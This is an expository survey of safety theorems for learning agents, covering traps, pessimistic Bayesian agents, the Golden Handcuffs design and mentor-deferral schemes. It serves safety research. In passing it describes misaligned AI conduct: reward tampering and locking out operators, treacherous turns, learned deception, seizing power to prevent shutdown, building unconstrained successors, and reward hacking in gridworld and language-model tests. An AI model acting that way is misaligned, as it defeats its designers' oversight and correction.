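# Whether exploration-safety guarantees address misaligned goals or only ignorance

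## What is an exploration-safety guarantee, and what is in dispute?

An exploration-safety guarantee is a theorem that bounds how likely a learning agent is to cause irreversible harm while it is still learning about its environment. These theorems concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program has to try things out because at the start it has no information about what its actions do. Mistakes in a video game do little harm because the game restarts, but in a chemical plant or an operating theatre a single trial can do irreparable damage. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that learn without making such trials, and have proved that the designs work under stated assumptions. They and their critics disagree about whether the proofs cover only accidents that come from not knowing the environment,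 or also some of the harm that comes from an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

### The learning agent

In the theory, the agent chooses an action at each step, and the environment returns an observation (whatever the sensors report) and a reward (a number, usually between 0 and 1). The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

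Agents in this literature maximize the whole stream of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy is the expected size of

V = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the sum so that V also lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of what it would count for now.

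The agent needs predictions to compare policies, and it gets them from world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the action taken. A Bayesian agent holds many world-models at once and gives each a weight. Its weights before it has seen any data are its prior, and its weights afterwards are its posterior. To update, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

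The update is a multiplication, so a model that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The proofs therefore need to assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has weight above zero. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume this for an agent whose hypotheses can include essentially every world-model that a computer program could express. Those models may depend on the entire history, so the environment never has to repeat a situation. However, nobody can run the agent as defined, because computing its posterior is intractable in general.

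### Why exploration is dangerous

Researchers usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best policy for that environment. A good learning algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Traps make this impossible. A trap is a state from which no later behaviour can recover a good outcome. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. An agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. It receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes *a*, but if it ever takes *b*, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must still choose a first action,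 and either choice leads to the trap in one of them. Choosing at random does not help. If the agent takes *b* first with probability *p*, then over T steps it loses on average about *p*T in one environment and (1 − *p*)T in the other, and at least one of these is T/2 or more. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it can only learn which environment it is in by taking an action that might lead to the trap.

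Textbooks contain many algorithms with proven regret bounds, but most of these bounds avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume that every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Others divide time into episodes and reset the agent after each one. A less obvious method is to compare the agent only with the best policy available from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which calls the two-action puzzle the "Heaven or Hell" problem, points out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success by this measure, because all its actions are equally bad from then on. Algorithms built for such bounds are dangerous in any environment with traps. Many have a phase of random exploration, and Kosoy notes that they end up entering every trap they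 encounter.

Sublinear regret may be too strong a requirement. Asymptotic optimality is weaker. It requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable from its current history shrink to zero with probability 1. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, even if they led it into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even an agent meeting this weaker standard ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

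The argument starts from a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose that a situation keeps recurring, and that the agent tries a certain action there only a finite number of times, say four. Consider an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries the action a fifth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the fifth attempt, so its history is the same in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both. But in the imaginary environment, each time the situation recurs, the agent could get a value of 1 by trying the action once more, and it never does. The gap between the value it gets and the value it could get does not shrink, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. This is a contradiction, because the imaginary environment is computable and the guarantee was supposed to hold in every computable environment.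 An induction extends the argument from single actions to plans of any length, so an asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: no course of action brings the value arbitrarily close to 1. The assumption is mild, and the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even in environments where it fails.

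Suppose there is always another occasion on which some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent will carry out that plan again and again, and its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. So with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point where no such occasions remain. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other powers too. They prove nearly the same result for agents that need only become optimal on average over time. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful.

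An agent can give up the guarantee of optimality and stop exploring. A plain Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected value under its posterior, will sometimes do this, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always yields a reward of 1/2. Another yields either 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever, and the agent gives "0 forever" a prior weight of 1/2. With γ = 0.9, never testing the uncertain action is worth 0.5, while testing it once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent has reason to explore early on. If a test at step 100 also fails, the weight on "0 forever" has risen to 102/103, a further test is worth at most about 0.455, and the agent settles for 1/2. It is then somewhat more cautious, but nothing ensures that it becomes cautious in time to avoid a trap. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) observe in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether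 such an agent avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

The literature has two remedies, pessimism and deferral to a mentor, and often combines them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent collects world-models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β, the pessimism level. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of those models. At β = 0.95, an untried plan has to look acceptable in every model in a set that holds more than 95% of the agent's belief. Such an agent tends to stay with what it has seen, so exploration is left to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. (Kosoy writes "advisor".) A step at which the agent lets the mentor choose is called a deferral, or query. Cohen and Hutter's proofs also assume realizability for the mentor, meaning that the mentor's policy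 is among the agent's hypotheses about how the mentor acts. Their safety result concerns events, which are yes-or-no properties of the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the agent has just opened the main valve". An event is unprecedented if neither the agent nor the mentor has yet caused it to occur in the agent's history. The hope is that an agent that leaves unprecedented events to a trustworthy mentor will not itself cause a catastrophe. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning relies on deferral without this worst-case planning. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online summary by a co-author of the "Try Everything" result, advises that an agent should not explore and should have a person or some other trusted entity do it instead.

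### Two agents and one button

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant, and the control panel has a button that destroys the plant. An ignorant agent presses the button to find out what it does. A knowing agent has an accurate world-model, correctly predicts the destruction, and presses the button because doing so increases its reward. This could happen if its designers rewarded it for a low count of alarms, since a destroyed plant sets off no alarms. A better world-model would have stopped the ignorant agent, but the knowing agent used its accurate world-model to choose the button.

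Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, put the distinction into an inequality. Let the true value of an agent be how well its behaviour serves the designers' own preferences, and let its competence be how well the same behaviour serves the goal it actually has, both measured in the real environment. Let misalignment be the expected difference between the two scores, once they are on a common scale. Then

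true value ≥ competence − misalignment.

The ignorant agent can do badly even with zero misalignment, because its competence is low. The knowing agent is highly competent, but the misalignment term cancels this out. Learning more about the environment raises competence but does not by itself reduce misalignment. The inequality gives only a lower limit, so an incompetent, misaligned agent may still happen to be useful. Everitt and Hutter thought this described most AI systems of 2018.

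*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws the same distinction. It presents a set of small grid puzzles for testing agents, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers want. It calls a problem a robustness problem if the reward and the score are identical, and a specification problem if they differ. It classes safe exploration as a robustness problem. Its example is a robot that must cross an island without touching the water, which would break it, even while it is learning. The reward in this example is correct, and the danger comes entirely from what the robot has not yet learned.

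A rerun of these puzzles with language models suggests that the two kinds of problem can occur separately in practice. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the grids as text to four models, without training them on the task or describing its purpose. All four nearly solved the island, scoring between 43.7 and 46.0 where the maximum is roughly 45. In a puzzle that punishes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. This evidence for the distinction is limited. The models, which were not the strongest of 2026, could often work out from the grid what its symbols meant, so the island hardly tested ignorance. Three of the four also did very badly on another robustness puzzle, in which a lava lake moves, even though the reward there was correct. None of the models was a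 pessimistic or deferring agent of the kind the theorems describe.

"The agent knows, and does it anyway" can describe quite different situations, and the theorems may bear on them differently.

The simplest case is a misspecified reward, which differs from what the designers want in some situations. In one of the puzzles by Leike and colleagues, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The designers want it to do laps around the track, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single tile. Sometimes the agent's own actions cause the mismatch. In another puzzle, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. It is then in a corrupt state, where the reward signal, and possibly the mentor too, no longer reflects what the designers want. Everitt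 and Hutter imagine a more capable agent, an automated system administrator that discovers a variable in memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts to encrypt the whole system with its own key so that nobody can lower the variable again.

The problem can also lie inside the learner, even when the reward is sound. If an agent considers every computable world-model, a few of those models may contain something like an agent with aims of its own. A malign hypothesis is one of the learner's hypotheses that predicts well for a time and then errs in a way that serves its own goal. Suppose such a hypothesis predicts every reading at the plant correctly for a thousand uneventful days and gains posterior weight. It then predicts, falsely, that pressing the button will raise output. An agent that presses the button is ignorant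 in the ordinary sense, because it believes something false, but the false prediction serves the hypothesis's goal.

The remaining case has no explicit list of hypotheses. Most current AI systems are large neural networks, and training rewards their behaviour without writing a goal into them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that sufficiently capable systems trained this way could come to pursue goals that people would find very undesirable, and could learn to deceive because deception earns more reward. Such a system might leave the button alone during every test and press it once the tests are over. A treacherous turn is the moment when a system that has behaved well in order to be trusted starts to act on a different goal. The term also fits the malign hypothesis, whose accurate predictions correspond to the good behaviour.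 Leike and colleagues connect the treacherous turn with their absent-supervisor puzzle, though the agent there needs no secret goal, only a reward that omits the punishment when the supervisor is absent.

The knowing agent may not know everything relevant. It knows that the plant will be destroyed and that the number in its reward channel will rise, but it may not know whether that number still measures what its designers intended. A designer could make the agent uncertain about this too, and therefore cautious. Everitt and Hutter allow for a similar ambiguity when they discuss agents that fail to protect their own goals from change, since such an agent's behaviour can be described as either incompetent or misaligned. Ebtekar and Cohen go further by offering a single pessimistic, mentor-guided agent as an answer to two problems they list separately: the need to explore everything, and the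 gap between the reward and the designers' intentions.

On the narrow reading, exploration-safety guarantees cover only ignorant agents, because the guarantees limit what an agent does while it lacks knowledge, not what it does when it understands the consequences and prefers them. On the wide reading, they also cover some knowing agents, because a wrong reward, a corrupt state or a malign hypothesis can count as something the agent does not know.

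## What do the theorems about pessimistic agents promise?

The main theorems about pessimistic agents cover two designs, the agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 and the Golden Handcuffs agent that Ebtekar and Cohen published in April 2026. Their safety theorems have much the same form. If an event has never happened, the agent will not be the first to cause it, provided the designers set one number high enough for that event. The designers need to know only roughly how hard the event is to describe, not what it is.

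### How the pessimistic agent chooses

At every step, Cohen and Hutter's agent collects world-models, starting with the most likely, until their weights total at least β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. Suppose the agent running the chemical plant has four world-models, with weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and β is 0.95. The two heaviest total only 0.90, so the agent adds the third, which brings the total to 0.97, and ignores the fourth. Running the plant as usual is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in the three kept models, and switching to an untried catalyst is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.5 for running as usual and 0.1 for switching, so the agent runs the plant as usual. An ordinary Bayesian agent would switch, because it averages over all four models, which gives about 0.8 for switching and 0.6 for running as usual. A less pessimistic agent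 with β = 0.85 would also switch, because it would keep only the first two models.

The agent must then decide whether to act on its plan or defer to the mentor. It keeps a second posterior over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor picks actions, and updates it only after steps when the mentor acted. The agent draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. If that exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the agent defers.

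The margin is always positive, but it can be arbitrarily small and sometimes exceeds 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing it uniformly between 0 and 2. If the mentor's sampled value is 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, the agent defers 10% of the time. The random draw matters because pessimistic planning would dismiss any hopeful hypothesis about what the mentor can achieve. With a random margin, the agent sometimes defers because of such a hypothesis, and the mentor rather than the agent then tests it.

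The agent also defers if every available policy has a worst case of exactly 0, regardless of what the sampled models predict. To stop it from deferring forever, the designers have to keep all real rewards above some small positive number. If they don't, the performance results fail but the safety results still hold, according to Cohen's online summary of the paper.

### Keeping up with the mentor

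Two of the results concern performance. Both assume realizability, for the environment and for the mentor.

By Corollary 6, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. More exactly, with probability 1 the value of the agent's own policy stops falling short of the mentor's by any fixed amount:

lim inf (V of the agent's policy − V of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0,

where both values are true values, measured from the agent's current history, and the limit is over time. By Corollary 7, the probability of deferring at a given step goes to 0, also with probability 1.

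The proofs rest on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. All the kept models come to agree with the true environment about what will happen if the agent carries on as it has been doing, because a model that continued to disagree would lose its weight and drop out. Suppose the mentor's policy were repeatedly better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The random draws would keep turning up pairs of models close to the truth, so the agent would keep deferring. It would then see the results of the mentor's policy, and all its kept models would come to predict them correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would rise towards its true value and overtake the worst-case value of the agent's current plan. Since the agent always picks the plan with the highest worst-case value, it would already have switched, which contradicts the assumption.

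These results are weaker than they may look. They hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence, so the agent might need a very long time to catch up with the mentor. They also compare the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation, so Corollary 6 would still hold for an agent that had already wrecked the plant. Protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

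### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result, Theorem 11, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Take any event E that a program can recognize from the history within certain limits on time and memory. Then, over the agent's whole lifetime,

P(the agent is never the first to make E happen) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here μ is the true environment and w(μ) is the prior weight the agent gives it. The constant c_E is positive and is smaller for events that are harder to describe. The mentor may still make E happen.

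The proof introduces an imaginary environment, μ_E, which matches the true environment μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by the prior weight of μ.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Each update therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If μ_E starts with a thousandth of μ's weight, it still has a thousandth of μ's weight after ten million days without E.

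The kept models hold more than β of the posterior, so the others together hold less than 1 − β. If μ_E has a posterior weight above 1 − β, it must therefore be among the kept models. Any plan whose next action makes E happen then has a worst case of 0. The agent does not make E happen, because it prefers a plan with a worst case above 0 if there is one and defers if there isn't.

So the agent can fail only if the weight of μ_E falls to 1 − β or below at some point. The weight of μ_E is always c_E times that of the true environment, so the true environment's weight must then have fallen to (1 − β)/c_E or below. This is unlikely, because observations from the true environment seldom lower its weight by much.

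Cohen and Hutter work out how unlikely this is from the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight. This reciprocal is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.5 to a coin being fair, which it is, and 0.5 to the coin landing heads 90% of the time. The reciprocal starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8, and tails lowers it to 1.2. Both are equally likely, so its expected value after the toss is still 2.

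By Doob's inequality, a martingale that cannot go negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever rising to c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain that if the chance were higher, a gambler could expect to profit by buying a share in the martingale and selling it once its price had risen c-fold, which is impossible with fair bets. The truth's weight therefore has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c. Setting w(μ)/c equal to (1 − β)/c_E gives the theorem's upper bound on the failure probability, (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

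A single condition also covers many events at once. If the truth's weight stays above (1 − β)/c_E throughout a run, the agent is safe with respect to E and to every other event whose constant is at least as large.

The limits on time and memory exist because μ_E has to be one of the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every world-model that a program can run within a given budget of time and memory. The program for μ_E is the program for μ plus a check at every step for whether E has happened. If the check uses little enough time and memory, the combined program stays within the budget. With a polynomial-time budget, for example, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time.

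Delayed harm needs more care, because an event in the theorem happens at the moment of an action. Suppose E is an explosion. The agent might bring the plant to a point where every available action causes one, and then defer to the mentor. Under the theorem, that explosion would count as the mentor's doing. E could instead be defined as "the agent has just taken an action that will eventually cause an explosion with probability at least 1%". Cohen's online summary points out that this is also an event, so the theorem can apply to it. But a program may need far more time to recognize this event than to recognize an explosion, so the event may fall outside the budget.

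### How close to 1 β has to be

*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, a thesis that develops the theory further, gives the guarantee for "any given novel event". For a fixed event, or for all events up to a fixed complexity, some β makes the agent safe. But no β below 1 works for all events, since c_E can be arbitrarily close to 0.

β must be extremely close to 1. Suppose w(μ) is 0.5 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.5 × c_E. Suppose also that the prior favours simple models in the usual way, halving a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. If describing E takes 10 bits, c_E is 2⁻¹⁰ and 1 − β can be at most about 5 in a million. If it takes 100 bits, 1 − β can be at most about 4 × 10⁻³³. A definition of serious injury in terms of a plant's sensor readings would probably take many more than 100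 bits, which is only about twelve characters of ordinary text.

At β = 0.95 the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With the same w(μ), the guarantee is just 20% for a 3-bit event, and there is none for a 4-bit event. The agent might still avoid such events, since the theorem gives only a lower limit on its safety. In the online summary, Cohen guesses that a much lower β would keep the agent from seizing control of its own reward, but offers only an informal argument.

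Experience can increase the weight on the truth, which is one of the two factors in the denominator. If the mentor takes the first N actions and the agent treats its posterior after them as a new prior, this weight can become quite large. The other factor, c_E, stays the same however long the agent watches the mentor, because no observation can distinguish μ_E from μ until E has happened.

A high β also means that the agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself and is less likely to outdo its mentor. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, and a safer way of running the plant can be as unprecedented as blowing it up. According to the online summary, the agent may not be very useful at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, commenting on the summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, compared pessimism with impact measures, which discourage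 an agent from changing the world too much. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. But he thought people underrated the point that an AI system which did nothing drastic in new situations would avoid the worst outcomes.

### Forbidden actions and useless changes

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular kinds of event. For Corollary 12, let E be the event that the agent has just taken an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0 in the current situation. By definition, the mentor never makes E happen, and the agent is probably never the first to do so, so E probably never happens. As β approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever does something its mentor never would goes to 0.

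A program must be able to check, within the same budget, whether the mentor has zero probability of taking a given action. If the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button that destroys the plant, Corollary 12 does not rule out the agent pressing it. By Theorem 11, the agent is still unlikely to be the first to press it.

Corollary 14, "Change is useless", concerns events that an agent might cause as a means to something else. For instance, an agent could want control of the plant's power supply so that nobody could switch it off and it could collect more reward. But in μ_E, the agent earns no reward after E. So, with at least the probability given in Theorem 11, any plan has a worst-case value of 0 once it causes E, and an unprecedented event cannot help the pessimistic agent achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter call this result fairly trivial given Theorem 11. They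 include it because many arguments about dangerous AI start from the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as power and resources.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent maximizes expected value over all its world-models, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, rather than selecting a set of models and planning for the worst of them. It is cautious because some of its hypotheses include a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this penalty never actually occurs. But an agent that regularly earns close to 1 has little to gain from a new scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

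The design adds an override. Whenever the best expected value available to the agent is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the penalty starting now and lasting forever. Its expected value is then at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, a suspicion of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor.

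The agent may have several mentors, who also take over at random times so that it can learn from them. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), one mentor begins a rollout, a stretch of steps during which that mentor chooses every action. Rollout length grows with the logarithm of t. For γ = 0.9, a rollout begins at the millionth step with probability 1% and lasts about 23 steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent keeps up with the best of its mentors. For every ε > 0, the expected number of steps, among the first T, at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps goes to 0. The comparison includes only mentors that the agent picks often enough. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter knew of no performance bound of this kind for environments so general. But the comparison again starts from the agent's current situation, so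 an agent in a trap could satisfy this theorem too. The theorem also assumes that the environment is realizable.

### Novelty as stopping complexity

The safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent depends on stopping complexity, a measure of how novel a moment is. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced the idea. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with the problem of telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. You can give the exit's number, but larger numbers take more digits. You can also say "the first exit after the first bridge", which stays short however far away the bridge is. You can't say "the last exit before the bridge", because the driver cannot know that an exit is the last one until it is too late to take it.

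The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at its end, without seeing what comes next. It is low if a short instruction can pick out the present moment as it arrives. "Stop the first time the main valve opens" is a short instruction, so the first opening of the valve is a novel moment. To pick out the 4,817th opening, a program would normally have to contain the number 4,817. When an event E happens for the *n*th time, the stopping complexity is at most K(E) + K(n) plus a constant, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E and K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify *n*.

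Novel moments must be rare. Each program halts at most once on any one history, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, so even an endless history contains at most 1,023 moments with a stopping complexity below 10. An agent can therefore hand over control at every sufficiently novel moment and still act for itself most of the time in the long run.

The measure does not always match what people would call novel. A program can count steps, so every early step has low stopping complexity, and so does step 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even if nothing unusual happens then.

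According to the safety theorem, when the stopping complexity is low enough relative to L, the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower and a mentor takes over. The proof applies the trick from Theorem 11 to all the world-models at once. For any world-model that fits the history so far and any program that halts at the present moment, the prior also contains a combination of the two, which behaves like the world-model until the program halts and then gives −L forever. The combination's description is longer than the world-model's only by the length of the halting program plus a constant. If the halting program is 10 bits long, such combinations hold at least 2⁻¹⁰ of the agent's belief, up to a constant factor. When L is large, even this small share brings the expected value below −1.

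The theorem has a simple consequence. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never makes E happen until one of its mentors has done so. The constant C is the same for all events, but the proof does not supply a number for it. Leaving C aside, an event that takes 10 bits to recognize requires L to be about 1,000, and one that takes 100 bits requires about 10³⁰. Each extra bit doubles L, just as each extra bit halves 1 − β for the older agent.

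The newer guarantee is nevertheless stronger. Theorem 11 leaves a chance of failure, because only the true environment has a copy that counts in the proof, and the true environment may lose weight through bad luck. In the Golden Handcuffs proof, every world-model has such copies, so the suspicion persists whichever models best fit the evidence. The result therefore holds with certainty and does not depend on w(μ). It would hold even if the true environment were missing from the agent's hypotheses, though the performance theorem would then fail. The event also only has to be decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether it has happened, however long that takes.

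Raising L further makes the agent require more than one precedent. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the agent will not cause any of the first 36 or so occurrences, and a mentor must cause all of them. Theorem 11 has no such gradual version, although one could apply it separately to events like "the valve has opened twice". Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which the override does not prevent.

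### Why nobody can run these agents

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for a nearly optimal version of their agent. The algorithm goes through the world-models in order of prior weight, replaying the entire history in each, until no unexamined model could be one it must keep. For the 100-bit event above, the list might contain up to about 10³⁰ models, because that many variants of the truth could have roughly the same weight as μ_E.

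The planning is harder still. To come within 0.01 of the best value when γ = 0.99, the algorithm plans 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations. The algorithm evaluates every possible sequence, more than 10⁴¹⁴ in total.

The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable. It extends AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over a mixture containing every computable environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's choices even in the limit, by giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can always distinguish a tie from a very small difference. If nearly optimal choices are enough, a program can find them in the limit, but nobody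 can tell when its provisional answer has become reliable.

The override depends on whether the agent's expected value has fallen to −1, and no program can decide that in every case. An approximation might still put the value above −1 when a mentor should take over.

Any practical version will have to use approximations, to which the proofs do not automatically apply. Cohen's online summary names this as one of the main reasons to doubt the approach. It suggests replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an early attempt at a working pessimistic agent, by a team of five with Cohen as their research mentor. Their agent outperformed the mentor it asked for help, avoided unsafe outcomes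 with high probability and eventually stopped asking. The demonstration is encouraging, but no theorem covers events that the team did not test.

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, an online post by one of the theorem's authors, proposes to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism by applying it only to certain questions. For example, an agent given statements labelled as truths or lies could be pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie and neutral towards every other risk. The designers would have to choose the questions in advance, whereas Theorem 11 protects against events that nobody thought to specify.

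## What do the theorems about asking a mentor for help promise?

Pessimistic agents stay safe by planning for bad outcomes. In two other lines of work, the agent instead relies on asking for help at the right moments. Vanessa Kosoy began one in 2017, called delegative reinforcement learning, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, later began the other. Results from both limit how much the agent loses, and how often it asks for help, over a given length of time. Cohen and Hutter's performance results give no such rate.

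### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy considers environments with a finite number of states. The agent starts with N hypotheses, all equally likely, and one of them is true. Each hypothesis specifies how actions change the state and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The reward depends only on the state and is the same in all N hypotheses. When the agent defers, the mentor's action takes effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the new state.

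Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The first condition means that the mentor never enters a trap. If ε is 0.01, the mentor can act suboptimally almost 99% of the time, as long as the agent can recover from those actions. Where no action leads to a trap, even a mentor that acts at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. The theorem assumes that the mentor is ε-sane under every hypothesis.

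The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This method, known as posterior sampling, would by itself lead the agent into traps, so Kosoy adds a check before every action. If the mentor would never take the action under any one of the hypotheses the agent still holds, the agent defers. Otherwise it goes ahead. The check works because a sane mentor never enters a trap, so any action that the true mentor might take is safe.

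In the puzzle with actions *a* and *b*, where one of the two leads to a reward of 0 forever, the agent has two hypotheses about which action is the trap. A sane mentor always takes *a* if *b* is the trap, and *b* if *a* is the trap. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, it defers, because the mentor would never take the agent's chosen action under the other hypothesis. If the agent then sees the mentor take *a*, the weight of the hypothesis that *a* is the trap drops to zero. The agent could not have safely found this out by itself, but after one deferral it takes *a* from then on.

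A far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent deferring for a very long time, so the agent drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. If the agent drops the true hypothesis, it loses the check's protection. With N hypotheses, the probability of dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1), which is just under 1% for N = 100 and η = 0.0001.

The threshold also limits the number of deferrals. Suppose the agent defers instead of taking its planned action. The hypothesis it drew, under which the mentor takes that action with probability above ε, has a weight of at least η. The hypotheses under which the mentor never takes that action also have a weight of at least η. Watching the mentor helps distinguish them, and Kosoy proves that each deferral yields information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of deferrals is at most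 ln N/(ηε), up to a constant factor.

With good choices of η and the interval length, the regret satisfies

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (m + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

provided γ is close enough to 1. Here A is the number of actions, m measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant that is the same for all problems. The regret is relative to the best policy for the true environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with discount factor γ plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound to a tenth. The bound on the number of deferrals grows only tenfold over the same change, apart from a small and shrinking probability of more. The agent therefore defers on a smaller and smaller share of its steps.

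Kosoy measures regret from the first step, so it includes the loss from falling into a trap, which Cohen and Hutter's performance results leave out. If an early trap would reduce the value from 1 to 0, a regret of 0.01 means that the agent has at most about a 1% chance of falling into it.

But the guarantee becomes informative only at very long horizons. Kosoy gives no value for C. If C were 1, an agent with 100 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.01 and m = 9 would need a horizon of about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps before the bound fell to 0.1. The agent might do much better than the bound. The designers also have to choose η and the interval length in advance for one particular γ.

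### Merely sane mentors and impending catastrophes

In a forerunner of this design, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor sees the reward, and the agent has to infer it from what the mentor does. The mentor therefore has to be fairly competent, in that its most likely action is always the best one. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, dropped this requirement and let the agent see the reward. The regret bound shrinks at the same rate as in the 2019 paper, (1 − γ)^(1/4). The 2017 conditions are slightly more lenient, because the action that the mentor takes with probability above ε only has to be nearly optimal. The 2017 version also covers corrupt states, where the reward and the mentor are unreliable, assuming the mentor never leads the agent into one. The 2019 paper omits corrupt states only for lack of space, according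 to *New paper* (2019), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate.

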